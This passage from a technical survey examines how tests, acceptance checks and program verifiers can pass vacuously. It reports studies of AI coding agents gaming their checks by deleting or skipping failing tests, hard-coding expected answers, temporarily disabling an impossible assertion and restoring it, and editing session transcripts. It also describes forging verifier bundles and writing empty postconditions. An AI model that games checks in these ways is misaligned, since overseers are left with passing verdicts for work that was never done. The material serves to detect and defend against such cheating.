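Membership in T₁ is to the left of the arrow, so it has negative polarity. Deleting a test from T₁ can therefore turn a failure into a pass, but never the reverse. An agent that can delete tests can always satisfy the requirement by removing every test that fails.

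Program verification has a standard remedy for a similar problem. Suppose a function's postcondition says only that a list must be in order when the function returns. The function could meet this and also erase an unrelated list, because the postcondition doesn't mention it. A *frame condition* states what must stay unchanged. Writing out everything that a function should leave alone would be tedious, so languages such as Dafny use a `modifies` clause, which lists what the function may change. If M is that list, the clause amounts to

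$$\forall x\,(x \notin M \rightarrow x_{end} = x_{start}),$$

where x ranges over the memory locations that existed when the function was called.

For a coding agent, M would contain the source files and exclude the required tests. Let T₀ be the set of required tests, fixed before the agent starts. The requirement becomes

$$\forall t\,\big(t \in T_0 \rightarrow (t \in T_1 \,\land\, t_{end} = t_{start} \,\land\, t \text{ passes})\big).$$

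The agent cannot shrink T₀, the set of required tests. The clause t ∈ T₁ requires each of these tests to exist, and the next clause rules out skipping or rewriting them. The frame must also cover the runner's configuration and any shared set-up code, since changing either can stop an intact test from running. Whoever chooses T₀ must still make sure it isn't empty.

Suppose a function converts text to an age, and the project has three tests. Test A checks that "42" returns 42, test B checks that the same text with spaces around it also returns 42, and test C checks that "-1" produces an error. The function passes A and B but fails C.

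| What the agent does | Tests in the repository | With the frame condition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the function alone | fail | fail |
| Deletes C | pass | fail, C is missing |
| Marks C as skipped | pass | fail, C has changed |
| Makes the function reject "-1" but not "-2" | pass | pass |
| Fixes the function | pass | pass |
| Fixes the function and renames C | pass | fail, C is missing |

After the agent deletes C, neither of the checks described earlier for an empty suite detects the deletion. pytest's exit code applies only when there are no tests at all. The replacement test from hardware verification substitutes false for "t passes". The result is equivalent to "there are no tests", which is untrue while A and B remain. The suite's pass is evidence about A and B but not about negative ages. Detecting the missing test requires comparing the suite with the original list.

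The fourth row shows the condition's main limit. A function that rejects only "-1" is wrong, but it passes the tests without changing or removing any of them. The last row shows a false alarm.

### Reading the verdict from a safe place

The frame condition is useless if the agent can write the pass or fail result or change the record of which tests were required. The GenProg repair that deleted the file of correct answers had this kind of access.

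Ghosh's system runs each agent in a sealed container, stops the container, copies out the files and runs hidden checks on the copy in a fresh container. A program outside the container also signs a log of everything the agent did. To show why this matters, Ghosh scripted an agent that broke a rule and then rewrote its own session transcript. A simple keyword judge missed the violation when it read the agent's copy but caught it in the outside copy. In 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5, the real agent never touched its transcript.

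In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests and then restored the file. These edits appear in the signed log but not in a comparison of the file's first and last versions. Dafny's `modifies` clause is stricter than such a comparison because the verifier checks every write, including one that the function later undoes. For agents, the equivalent is a log of each change or a file system that blocks writes to the tests. A temporary edit doesn't affect a verdict that comes from the restored tests, but it undermines an agent's claim that the tests passed earlier in the run.

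Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks, because agents lost useful feedback. Performance recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop special-casing or universal comparisons.

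### Three ways to detect cheating

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on 154 problems, using OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI as the agents. They withheld up to 30% of each problem's tests, flagged any change to the test files, and asked language models to judge the final program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these cheated, and three used a *heuristic*, a shortcut that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic programs, all from Claude Code, passed all the visible and hidden tests.

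Edit detection flagged the five deletions and one edit to the test script, all by Gemini. The submitted program was correct in all six runs. Gabor and colleagues count the edit as cheating because it removed the time limit, but the program would also have passed the original script. Edit detection flagged none of the 13 cases of hard-coded answers, because those agents left the test files unchanged.

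The best judges did well on problems with clear answers. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the judge's input was only the problem and the final program, so it could not have detected a deleted test. A developer who worries about both special-casing and changes to the tests needs the judge for the first and edit detection for the second.

Judges are less reliable on larger programs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judges caught 86–89% of cheats on the contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's explanation that a change preserved "backward compatibility", although the change contradicted the task. Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats, but those were all simple special cases in short programs. Fixed rules that searched the outside record caught 27 of them.

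### When good work changes the tests

Programmers have good reasons to edit tests. If they rename a function, every test that calls it must change, and if they remove a feature, its tests should go too. Tests can also be wrong. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) lists *Spec-test contradiction* as one of the defect categories.

This is also the main objection to ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues say that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even against instructions, and Phan and colleagues point out that inconsistent tests can lead agents to make repairs they openly disclose. A pilot by Ghosh with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, supports this. When the prompt did not forbid editing tests, the agent edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and said so every time. When the prompt forbade it and asked the agent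 to say if the tests could not all pass, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs.

The objection weakens ImpossibleBench as a measure of dishonesty more than it weakens the case for a frame condition. Even a well-meant edit changes the standard for the agent's own work, so somebody else should approve it. A frame condition can allow for this in several ways:

- It can cover only a named list of required tests, so that agents may add tests and edit any others.
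- The grader can restore the original tests before running them, instead of rejecting work that changed them. In the example above, the agent that fixed the function and renamed C would then pass, and the one that deleted C would still fail.
- If the task requires new behaviour or a new interface, a person can approve the changed tests separately and make them the new required set.

Restoring the original tests doesn't work when a legitimate change, such as renaming a function, makes them impossible to run. The reviewer then has to decide whether the new tests are as demanding as the old ones. Mutation testing, which runs tests on deliberately broken versions of a program, can help. If the old tests failed on a version that accepts negative ages, the new ones should too.

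In one control experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on bug-fixing tasks and restored the graded tests before each verdict, so editing the tests could not earn a reward. The models then cheated less on the ImpossibleBench version of SWE-bench than they had before training. The same models cheated far more on the contest problems after training on tasks that rewarded cheating. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of restoring the tests.

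### Wrong programs that pass intact tests

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches for 49 SWE-bench tasks that would pass the unmodified tests without solving the problem. In an average run, the model produced a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix for 58% of the tasks. Not every difference is an error, but on 22% of the tasks the behavior differed on an input described in the bug report.

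The attacker was trying to cheat, so these figures measure how weak the tests are, not how ordinary agents behave. Rajan also examined 873 patches that other researchers had used as training data because the patches passed their tests. A model reviewer judged 60 (about 7%) to be wrong fixes. One of the 60 was written to recognize the exact value that its test checked.

Agents can also change why an intact test passes. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django. Programs often hold output back briefly, and a *flush* command sends it on at once, but Django's flush command didn't reach the underlying output. The project's test writes text, flushes, writes again, and checks whether the underlying output received a flush at any point.

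One agent left the flush command broken and added an automatic flush after every write. The test passed because the writes had already triggered flushes. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the explicit command, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush command, although these had worked before the change.

The project's original test was weak even for correct repairs. Gao removed the explicit flush from the test and bypassed the writes, and the official fix still passed because a flush also occurred when Python discarded the object. So even when no agent has edited the test, a pass can be vacuous for the explicit flush the test was written to check.

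## Acceptance checks that approve a deleted file

A coding agent that cannot edit the tests can still change what they check. If an acceptance check only looks for faults in a file, an agent can pass it by deleting the file. *Bounded Loops* documents this in a catalogue of 69 agent tasks in areas such as accounting, law and software. Each task comes with a faulty starting file, a prompt and an acceptance check, usually a short program. The check runs after each attempt, and the agent keeps trying until it passes or runs out of attempts.

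The agent cannot edit the check or its reference data, and the system ignores anything the agent writes about its own progress. These rules would have stopped the agents that edited tests on ImpossibleBench, but they don't help if the check accepts an empty file.

### Books that balance because they are empty

One task gives the agent a ledger that does not reconcile. The check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category. The easiest way to pass was therefore to delete every transaction. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the check did not enforce this, and the task shipped this way for three releases.

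Let P be the condition that a check applies to the agent's files, and let ∅ be the state in which those files are missing or empty. *Bounded Loops* calls the check vacuous if

$$P(\varnothing)\ \text{holds}.$$

The proof that such a check is unsafe constructs an agent that deletes its files on its first attempt and does nothing else. The agent has permission to write to these files, so the guard against tampering does not stop it. The check then evaluates P(∅), which is true, and returns a pass. The system stops at the first pass and records the task as done. The log contains a genuine passing verdict even though the agent did none of the work, so no later step can distinguish this run from an honest one.

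A null agent would not have exposed the flaw in the ledger check, because it leaves the faulty ledger in place and the check correctly rejects it. Finding the flaw requires testing with an agent that deletes the ledger.

A reviewer who reads the code line by line can also miss the fault. Debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories, so each line looks correct, but all these conditions also hold when there are no transactions.

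### A search that finds only what it already knows

Another task is meant to catch invented legal citations. Its check read a file of known law reporters, the series that publish court decisions, and built a search pattern from their abbreviations. It then looked up each match in the same file. The developers gave it an invented case, *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*. The file did not list F.3d, so the search found no citations to reject and the check passed.

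In this case the document is intact, but the set that the check built from it is empty. Requiring at least one match would catch a document whose only citation is invented, but it would miss an invented citation among ten real ones. A safer search would first find anything shaped like a citation, such as a number, an abbreviation and another number, and then check it against the list.

According to the documentation, the check would flag any citation that was not a real case. But an invented citation may well name a reporter that is not on the list, so the check was least reliable for the citations its users most needed it to catch.

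### Requiring the work to be there

The remedy in *Bounded Loops* is an existence obligation, which changes the condition on the agent's files F to

$$F \neq \varnothing \;\land\; P(F).$$

The developers made the repaired check for the ledger stricter. It has a list of the original transactions' identifiers and requires all of them to remain. To see why this is stronger, suppose the ledger starts with a debit of 100, a credit of 100, a debit of 40 and a credit of 30 that should be 40. All four entries have categories.

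| What the agent does | Original check | Also requires a non-empty ledger | Also requires all four entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fails | fails | fails |
| Deletes every entry | passes | fails | fails |
| Deletes the last two entries | passes | passes | fails |
| Sets every amount to zero | passes | passes | passes |
| Corrects 30 to 40 | passes | passes | passes |

Requiring the ledger to be non-empty stops an agent from deleting every entry, but the agent can still keep the entries that already balance and delete the rest. Requiring a fixed set of entry identifiers prevents this, like the fixed list of required tests in the previous section, because the agent can no longer shrink the set that the check covers. But a ledger with the right identifiers and every amount set to zero still passes. Catching that takes another condition, such as comparing the amounts with the original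 invoices.

Pinning can also make a check too strict. If two of the entries were duplicates, the right repair would be to delete one, but the check would reject that repair. *Bounded Loops* warns that the number of items to require is a matter of judgement. It treats its lists of known reporters and software releases as incomplete, so a check may reject only what it can show to be wrong. This protects real but obscure citations, though a check may have to let some invented ones through or pass them to a person.

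### Measuring the false-accept rate

The *false-accept rate* of a check is the share of defective work it passes, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of good work it fails. A report needs both rates, because a check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

The developers measured these rates with mutants, which they made by damaging files that an agent had completed and the check had accepted. People who test their own check tend to invent the defects they wrote it to catch. To reduce this bias, the developers gave the program that made the mutants no access to the checks, and had it label each mutant as defective or harmless according to the edit, before any check ran. Five other coding agents also wrote mutants after reading a task's stated purpose but not its check.

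*Bounded Loops* reports 47 defects in checks that had already passed review and shipped, and describes every one as vacuous. Its own breakdown does not support that description:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The check accepted a defective mutant | 20 |
| The check still accepted one after a partial fix | 14 |
| The check reported that it could not judge, when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
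| The check rejected good work | 2 |

Only the first two rows, which total 34 defects, are false accepts, and a false accept is not necessarily vacuous. For example, one mutant written by an agent pinned a software dependency to a version that was never released. The check examined that line and wrongly accepted it, so the pass was not vacuous because it depended on the work.

In the third row, a check could return "unable to judge" as well as pass or reject, and 24 checks did so when the agent's file was empty or malformed. Of 233 mechanically produced mutants, 84 received this answer. The false-accept rate looked perfect because it left out these difficult cases.

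### From zero to 23.3%

After repairing the checks, the developers ran the mutants again. The checks accepted all 62 harmless mutants and rejected all 209 defective ones. Zero false accepts in 209 gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the false-accept rate.

They then tried a new family of mutants without changing the checks. These mutants keep a file's structure but remove its content. Examples are a data file with every field present but blank, a document with headings and no text, and a Python module whose functions do nothing. Of 67 such mutants, 21 passed the checks.

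The developers examined those 21 and found that seven had been wrongly labeled defective. One task requires tests to contain no hard-coded pauses. Emptying the functions removes the pauses, so the check correctly passed the result. Without those seven, 14 of 60 defective mutants passed, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%. They describe re-examining only the mutants that passed, so any mislabeled mutants among the other 46 are still in the total, and removing them would raise the rate.

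The checks did not get worse between the two measurements. Of the 209 original mutants, 171 came from applying three operations to each of 57 tasks: empty the file, fill it with whitespace, or replace its contents with filler text. All three destroy the whole file, so a single repair that makes a check reject empty or meaningless files may catch all three. The developers had also used these mutants to find the faults and confirm the repairs, so scoring the checks on the same set doesn't show how well they catch mutants the developers hadn't used.

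The 1.8% bound accounts for chance within a set of mutants, but not for kinds of defect that the set leaves out. More mutants from the same three operations would have tightened the bound without revealing anything new. A new family of mutants can reveal something, but only until the developers repair what it finds. After that, it has the same problem as the first family. The 23.3% figure isn't the "true" rate either, because another family would give a different number.

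Three of the 14 involve a flaw that the developers had already fixed in another check. That check, on operating manuals, had accepted the required headings with nothing beneath them. The similar checks on privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements did not get the same fix until after this measurement, so a data-processing agreement with headings but no clauses still passed. The first family of mutants could not expose the flaw, because emptying a file also removes the headings, and all four checks correctly fail without them.

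A false-accept rate also applies to one submission, whereas an agent may get several attempts. If a check accepts a share α of defective submissions and an agent makes m independent defective attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

Even if a check approves only 1.8% of bad attempts, the chance that it approves at least one in ten is about 17%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because an agent that learns from each rejection is not making independent attempts. Two systems with the same check and the same reported rate can therefore let through different amounts of bad work if their retry limits differ.

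Requiring work to pass a second check as well as the first can lower the false-accept rate and never raises it, because everything accepted has still passed the first check. This is true even if the second check is an unreliable language model. However, a poor second check may reject much more correct work, and adding one never reduces the false-reject rate.

### When the work supplies the answer

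An existence obligation, which requires something to be present, only helps when something is missing. *Bounded Loops* describes a different fault, *self-attestation*, in which the thing being checked supplies the value that the check tests.

A check on a subject s has the form Q(f(s)), where f extracts a value from s and Q is the criterion for that value. The check is self-attested if s can set f(s) whether or not s has the property being checked. A defective s can then pass by supplying a value that satisfies Q, however strict Q is.

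The system that runs the tasks required every passing verdict to include a non-empty reason. It enforced this by calling the reason's `strip` method to remove surrounding whitespace, then checking that some text was left. In Python, however, a programmer can define a string subclass with its own `strip` method. An acceptance check could return an empty string whose `strip` method returned "looks-fine", and the system would accept it. An existence obligation would not have helped, since the object was present and its `strip` method returned text. The developers' remedy is to call Python's built-in `str.strip` on the object, because the object cannot override that.

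The other two cases have the same structure. In the second, an installer passed its test but failed for users, because the test used a stand-in for Python that accepted every installation, while many real systems refuse the kind the installer attempted. In the third, the log was supposed to record independently which check had evaluated the work, but the system got that information from the check itself. The developers fixed this by recording the name the system had used to select the check.

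In each case, the fix is to get the value from a source that the subject does not control. The fluid-flow grader in ReviveBench needed the same fix because it used the divergence figure that the program itself reported.

Two commercial coding agents found the three faults while auditing code they had not written, and the developers reproduced each one by hand. Testing with the mutants could not have revealed these faults, because the mutants alter only the agent's work and the faults lie in the surrounding system. The developers exclude them from the 47 and, with only three cases, give no rate.

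### Tests that check nothing

The developers also searched their own test suite, which had 2,811 test functions, and found 14 vacuous tests. Three were security tests, including one that no tool available to an agent accepts a file path. When the developers stopped the system from registering any tools, all three still passed. The vacuous tests took two forms, which look like this in Python:

```python
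# Form 1: the assertion is inside the loop
for tool in tools:
    assert not takes_path(tool)

# Form 2: collect the violations, then assert that there are none
bad = [tool for tool in tools if takes_path(tool)]
assert not bad
```

If `tools` is empty, the first test executes no assertion. The second executes one, but only on an empty list of violations. Adding `assert tools` at the start of each test fixes both. The first version of the developers' search tool found only the first form. They found the second in a test that one of them had written earlier the same day, after hours of fixing the same fault elsewhere.

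Researchers had already studied the first form under another name. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) defines a rotten green test as a passing ("green") test that contains assertions but executes none of them. One example, from the programming language and environment Pharo, was meant to check a method that prints a collection with commas between its elements, but it looked for the output in a string that the method never changed. The string stayed empty, so the loop over its parts, which contained the only assertion, never ran. Someone reported the problem in February 2013, and the test was still in Pharo at the end of 2017.

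The tool DrTest first reads a test's code to see whether it contains assertions, either directly or through helper functions. It then runs the test and records whether any of them execute. It needs both steps because some tests contain no assertions on purpose and only check that the code runs without crashing. It also raises some false alarms, for instance when a test has an assertion that always fails at a point that a correct program never reaches.

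In a larger study with the same title, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) found that 294 of 19,905 tests in mature Pharo projects, or about 1.5%, were rotten. *RTj* (2019) counts a Java test as rotten if even one of its assertions does not execute, and reports 427 such tests in 26 projects. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) found that some rotten tests in Pharo and Python had been hiding real bugs. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes detection built into a popular C++ test framework, which requires no separate tool or changes to developers' tests.

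Ordinary coverage counts every statement that the tests execute. Checked coverage, which Schuler and Zeller (2011) presented in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, counts only the statements that influence an assertion. Their tool finds these statements by tracing back through the run from the values used in the assertions. A test that runs a whole program and asserts nothing may reach 100% ordinary coverage, but its checked coverage is zero. In seven open-source projects, they found checked coverage more sensitive to missing assertions than mutation testing. *State Field Coverage* (2025) describes both checked coverage and mutation testing as computationally expensive.

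Ball and Kupferman look at the specification instead. When the specification is a program, a tool can mark each branch that the tests execute. If all the tests pass but a branch is unmarked, the pass is vacuous, because replacing that branch with "return false" would not have changed the result.

One of their examples is a procedure that should replace every 01 in a string with 21. When it reads 00, it wrongly copies both zeros and skips past them, so it misses a 01 that begins with the second zero. An input such as 0110100 executes every branch of the procedure, so ordinary coverage is complete, and the output, 2112100, is correct. But the specification has a separate branch for 001, which this input never reaches. The simplest input that does is 001, for which the procedure returns 001 instead of 021.

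Applied to the two forms of vacuous test above, with an empty list of tools, the three methods would give different results:

| Method | Assertion inside the loop | Collect, then assert |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten-test detection | detects it | misses it, because an assertion executes |
| Checked coverage | no statement counts as checked | the code that produced the empty list counts as checked |
| Marking the specification's branches | detects it | detects it if the `if` inside the list counts as a branch |

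Branch marking would also have caught the empty ledger, because the code that checks each transaction's category would never have run. It could miss the invented citation, because one real citation elsewhere in the document is enough to mark the branch.

Ball and Kupferman limit their method to branches that can lead to a verdict of "true". The other branches return "false", and a test can reach them only when the system has a bug. But in an acceptance check, those branches reject bad work, and a suite of only good examples never runs them.

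### Deleting a verifier's refusals

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) tested those branches directly. Hill's verifier checks bundles of results from software and AI evaluations. Each bundle contains data files, a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and headline numbers that the verifier should be able to recalculate from the data. An outside engineer got a false bundle past it by replacing a data file with the single word `null` and updating the fingerprint to match. The headline number was 9,999 results, although the original file had held three. The verifier found nothing in the new file to contradict that number, so it reported a pass.

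After merging the engineer's fix, Hill found four more forgeries that passed:

| What the forger changes | Why the verifier accepted it |
|---|---|
| Writes the headline numbers as text, such as "9999" | it compared only values stored as numbers |
| Deletes the instruction to recalculate a number | nothing required an instruction for every data file |
| Writes "Critical" instead of "critical" for failed cases | it gave unknown severity labels a weight of zero |
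| Deletes the stamps that identify the evaluation | it compared stamps only if they were present |

In Hill's example, capital letters lowered a vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0 because the failed cases no longer counted, so the recalculation agreed with the forged headline score. The stamps resemble self-attestation, since the check rejects a wrong stamp but a forger can avoid the comparison by leaving the stamp out. The right repair for the stamps is therefore an existence obligation, which requires them to be present.

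Hill then measured how many of the verifier's refusals were tested. A refusal is a code statement that adds a reason for rejection to the verifier's list of failures. Hill disabled the refusals one at a time. Each time, he ran the unit tests and gave the verifier a valid bundle that should pass and 16 forged bundles that should fail. If no result changed, that refusal was untested. This is mutation testing of the checker's own code, whereas *Bounded Loops* alters the work that a checker receives.

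| Version of the verifier | Refusals | Deletions that the tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before fixing the four forgeries | 112 | 37 (33%) |
| After fixing them | 119 | 39 (33%) |
| After adding tests for the untested refusals | 119 | 112 (94%) |
| Later version, with more refusals and tests | 143 | 143 (100%) |

At the start, 75 of the 112 refusals could be deleted undetected. Fixing the four forgeries closed real holes, but the same number of the original refusals could still be deleted undetected. The fixes also added seven refusals, of which the tests covered only two. As with the headings that lacked clauses, repairing the known cases left similar ones unrepaired.

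Hill points out that much of the gain in the third row follows from the method of testing refusals one by one, since a test written to fail when a particular refusal disappears will raise a score that counts such failures. The useful part was the search for an input that triggers each refusal, which showed that two refusals were dead code that no bundle could reach. The score also fell on later occasions when Hill added refusals without tests, so the scoring now runs automatically with a minimum of 99%.

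Hill had written the 16 forged bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse. On their own, they caught only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could have caught at most 16, because each bundle can expose no more than one deletion. A bundle that triggers a single refusal gets through only when that refusal is deleted, and one that triggers two is still rejected if either is deleted.

The measurement itself once passed vacuously. Hill's first run after the fixes counted all 119 deletions as caught, but only because two tests were already failing before any deletion, which made the suite fail every time. The tool now runs only if all tests pass on the unaltered verifier.

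Hill's 67% of untested refusals, the 23.3% of hollowed-out files that passed in *Bounded Loops*, and the 1.5% of rotten tests in Pharo measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully compared or averaged. Each describes one system or one collection of projects. In the first two cases, the system's builders also designed the measurement, and Hill's verifier had only judged bundles from Hill's own projects. The figures show that such faults can be common in code that people had tested and relied on, but not how common the faults are elsewhere.

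A verifier can score perfectly on Hill's measure and still lack a refusal it needs. The measurement identified three of the four forgeries, because each avoided a refusal that no test covered. It could not identify the deleted instruction, because the verifier had no refusal for that case to delete. While Hill was writing up the results, the same outside engineer reported another vacuous pass for which the verifier had no refusal. One file in the bundle was only a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, although the verifier was supposed to ensure that the bundle contained everything. The version that scored 143 out of 143 accepted the bundle. Hill does not count this as a fifth forgery, because the verifier rejects the same bundle on a computer that lacks the linked file.

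## Verified programs whose specification says almost nothing

Unlike a test suite, a program verifier covers every input that the precondition allows, so an agent can't pass by recognizing particular inputs. But the proof establishes only what the postcondition requires, and the language model that writes the program often writes the postcondition too.

### What a verifier proves

In Dafny, the keyword `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` introduces a postcondition. Dafny translates the program and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called Z3, as *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes. This method finds the largest number in a list, where `|nums|` is the length of the list:

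```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= m
  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny cannot examine each pass separately. It relies instead on *loop invariants*. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Dafny must prove that these conditions hold before the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. Here the last invariant is that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers. The loop ends when i reaches the length of the list,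 so m is then at least as large as every number in the list.

Let P be the precondition, Q the postcondition and C(x) the program's output for input x. Dafny proves

$$\forall x\,\big(P(x) \rightarrow Q(x, C(x))\big).$$

If a method has no `ensures` clause, Q is "true", and the formula holds for every program C. Dafny still proves that the method terminates, never reads outside the list and respects the preconditions of any methods it calls, but it doesn't check the method's answer.

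Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the problem with this same task. Suppose an agent submits a method that always returns 0, and compare it with the loop above under three postconditions:

| Postcondition | Always returns 0 | The loop above |
|---|---|---|
| None | verifies | verifies |
| m ≥ 0 | verifies | fails |
| m is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | fails | verifies |

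The middle postcondition, m ≥ 0, accepts the useless program even though its answer of 0 is wrong for the list [5, 3, 7]. It also rejects the correct program, because the right answer for [−5, −3] is −3, which is negative.

### Proofs without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often a verified program has any postcondition. They reproduced the method of *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025). A language model writes a Dafny program and revises it until the verifier accepts it, and a compiler then translates it into an ordinary programming language. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of Python exercises. HumanEval, the easiest, has 164 short problems.

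| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted programs that ran and failed the tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

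The last row is calculated from the published counts. On LiveCodeBench, more than a third of the verified programs that ran failed the tests, so verification was weak evidence that a program worked. On HumanEval, most of the programs were correct, but the proofs did little to ensure this.

The likely cause is an example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program with several `expect` statements, each giving the result for a particular input. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Claude Opus produced programs of the same form, though Vempaty and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. They do not blame the original method for this, but they object to summarizing its results by the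 verifier's acceptance rate.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests 6.5 to 14 percentage points less often than programs without one. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that writing them makes programs worse.

### A check that reads only names

The 1.9% figure comes from a check that Vempaty and colleagues call the *ensures-binding gate*. It is meant for projects that keep the specification in its own file. Such a file might define a predicate, a named true-or-false condition, called `MaxCorrect`. The gate accepts a method if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function from that file:

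$$\exists i\ \exists p\,\big(p \in Preds(S) \land p \in Ids(E_i)\big),$$

where E₁ to Eₙ are the method's postconditions, Preds(S) is the set of names that the specification file S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names in Eᵢ. A method with no postconditions fails, whereas it would have passed vacuously if the gate had required *every* postcondition to mention the specification.

The gate takes under 10 milliseconds because it needs no solver, but it can pass weak specifications and fail strong ones. If the file defines `MaxCorrect(m)` as m ≥ 0, a method with the postcondition `MaxCorrect(m)` passes the gate. The correct loop above fails the gate because its postconditions are written out in full and mention no separate predicate. Vempaty and colleagues therefore warn that failing the gate does not prove a specification empty. The 3.4% of verified HumanEval programs that had a postcondition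 but failed the gate may have been well specified. Another 94.7% had no postcondition, and that result doesn't depend on where a pipeline keeps its specifications.

A different text check is useful when a person supplies the specification and an agent writes only the program and proof. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) requires every original `requires` and `ensures` clause to appear in the agent's file, much like a frame condition that protects tests. It also rejects `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a fact without proof. An agent could still keep `ensures MaxCorrect(m)` and redefine `MaxCorrect` as "true", so a language model reviews the file for such tricks.

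Breen and colleagues' results show how much more a proof can establish when the specification is good. They wrote specifications for 250 contest problems, had a language model review them, and corrected the 14 that it flagged. On the easy and medium problems, their agent produced 127 verified programs. Of these, 38 passed the original contest tests and 89 ran out of time or memory, with no wrong answers observed. The specifications generally did not limit running time or memory, so the proofs gave no assurance about either.

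### Specifications that are present but too weak

Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, has one agent write the specification and another write the program. It applies the gate to every component, so all 18,008 components that it verified pass. They tested VCG on two sets of problems in the programming language Rust and ran hidden tests on every program whose components had all been proved:

| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
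|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that is too weak would explain these failures, since a program could satisfy it and still give wrong answers. But so would an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a wrong test, or a program that is too slow. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause, and the results from *AxDafny* suggest that slow programs could account for many of them.

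A program can also be correct while its specification is poor. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. When Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications of those programs, only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. Not all of the rest are too weak, because the checks also reject preconditions that differ from the reference and postconditions that exclude correct answers.

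### Testing a postcondition with wrong outputs

The check on postconditions came from Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), whose *VeriContest* is a benchmark of 1,006 problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Their tool Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They run it on correct outputs, which it should accept, and on wrong outputs, which it should reject. For example, if a program should return the maximum of a list, 0 is a wrong output for [5, 3, 7]. The postcondition m ≥ 0, where m is the output, accepts 0, so it is too weak.

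This is closely related to the vacuity checks for hardware. The verifier has proved that Q(x, C(x)) is true. The test keeps the postcondition Q but replaces the program's output C(x) with a wrong value y, and the verdict should change to false. If no replacement at all can change the verdict, so that

$$\forall x\,\forall y\ Q(x, y),$$

then the output has no effect on the postcondition and every program passes vacuously. A missing postcondition has this property. The condition m ≥ 0 does not, because −1 violates it, but among non-negative answers it cannot tell a right one from a wrong one.

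Hardware verifiers strengthen the formula instead. Replacing the whole postcondition with false would be useless here, because no terminating program can meet it, so the test would suggest that the postcondition matters even when there is none. A milder strengthening can be more informative. For the program that always returns 0, Dafny would still accept m = 0 in place of m ≥ 0, which would immediately show an engineer what was wrong. However, a stronger postcondition can also verify when the original contract is right. If the task allows any match, a search function may happen to return the first one, and "returns the first match" would verify even though the contract was right to leave it out. Checking the specification against wrong outputs avoids this confusion because the task determines which outputs are wrong.

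Xie and colleagues obtained their wrong outputs from flawed programs that a language model wrote, from automatic mutants of the correct programs, and by changing correct outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. It exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak in specifications that human experts had already reviewed. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted [−9, −8].

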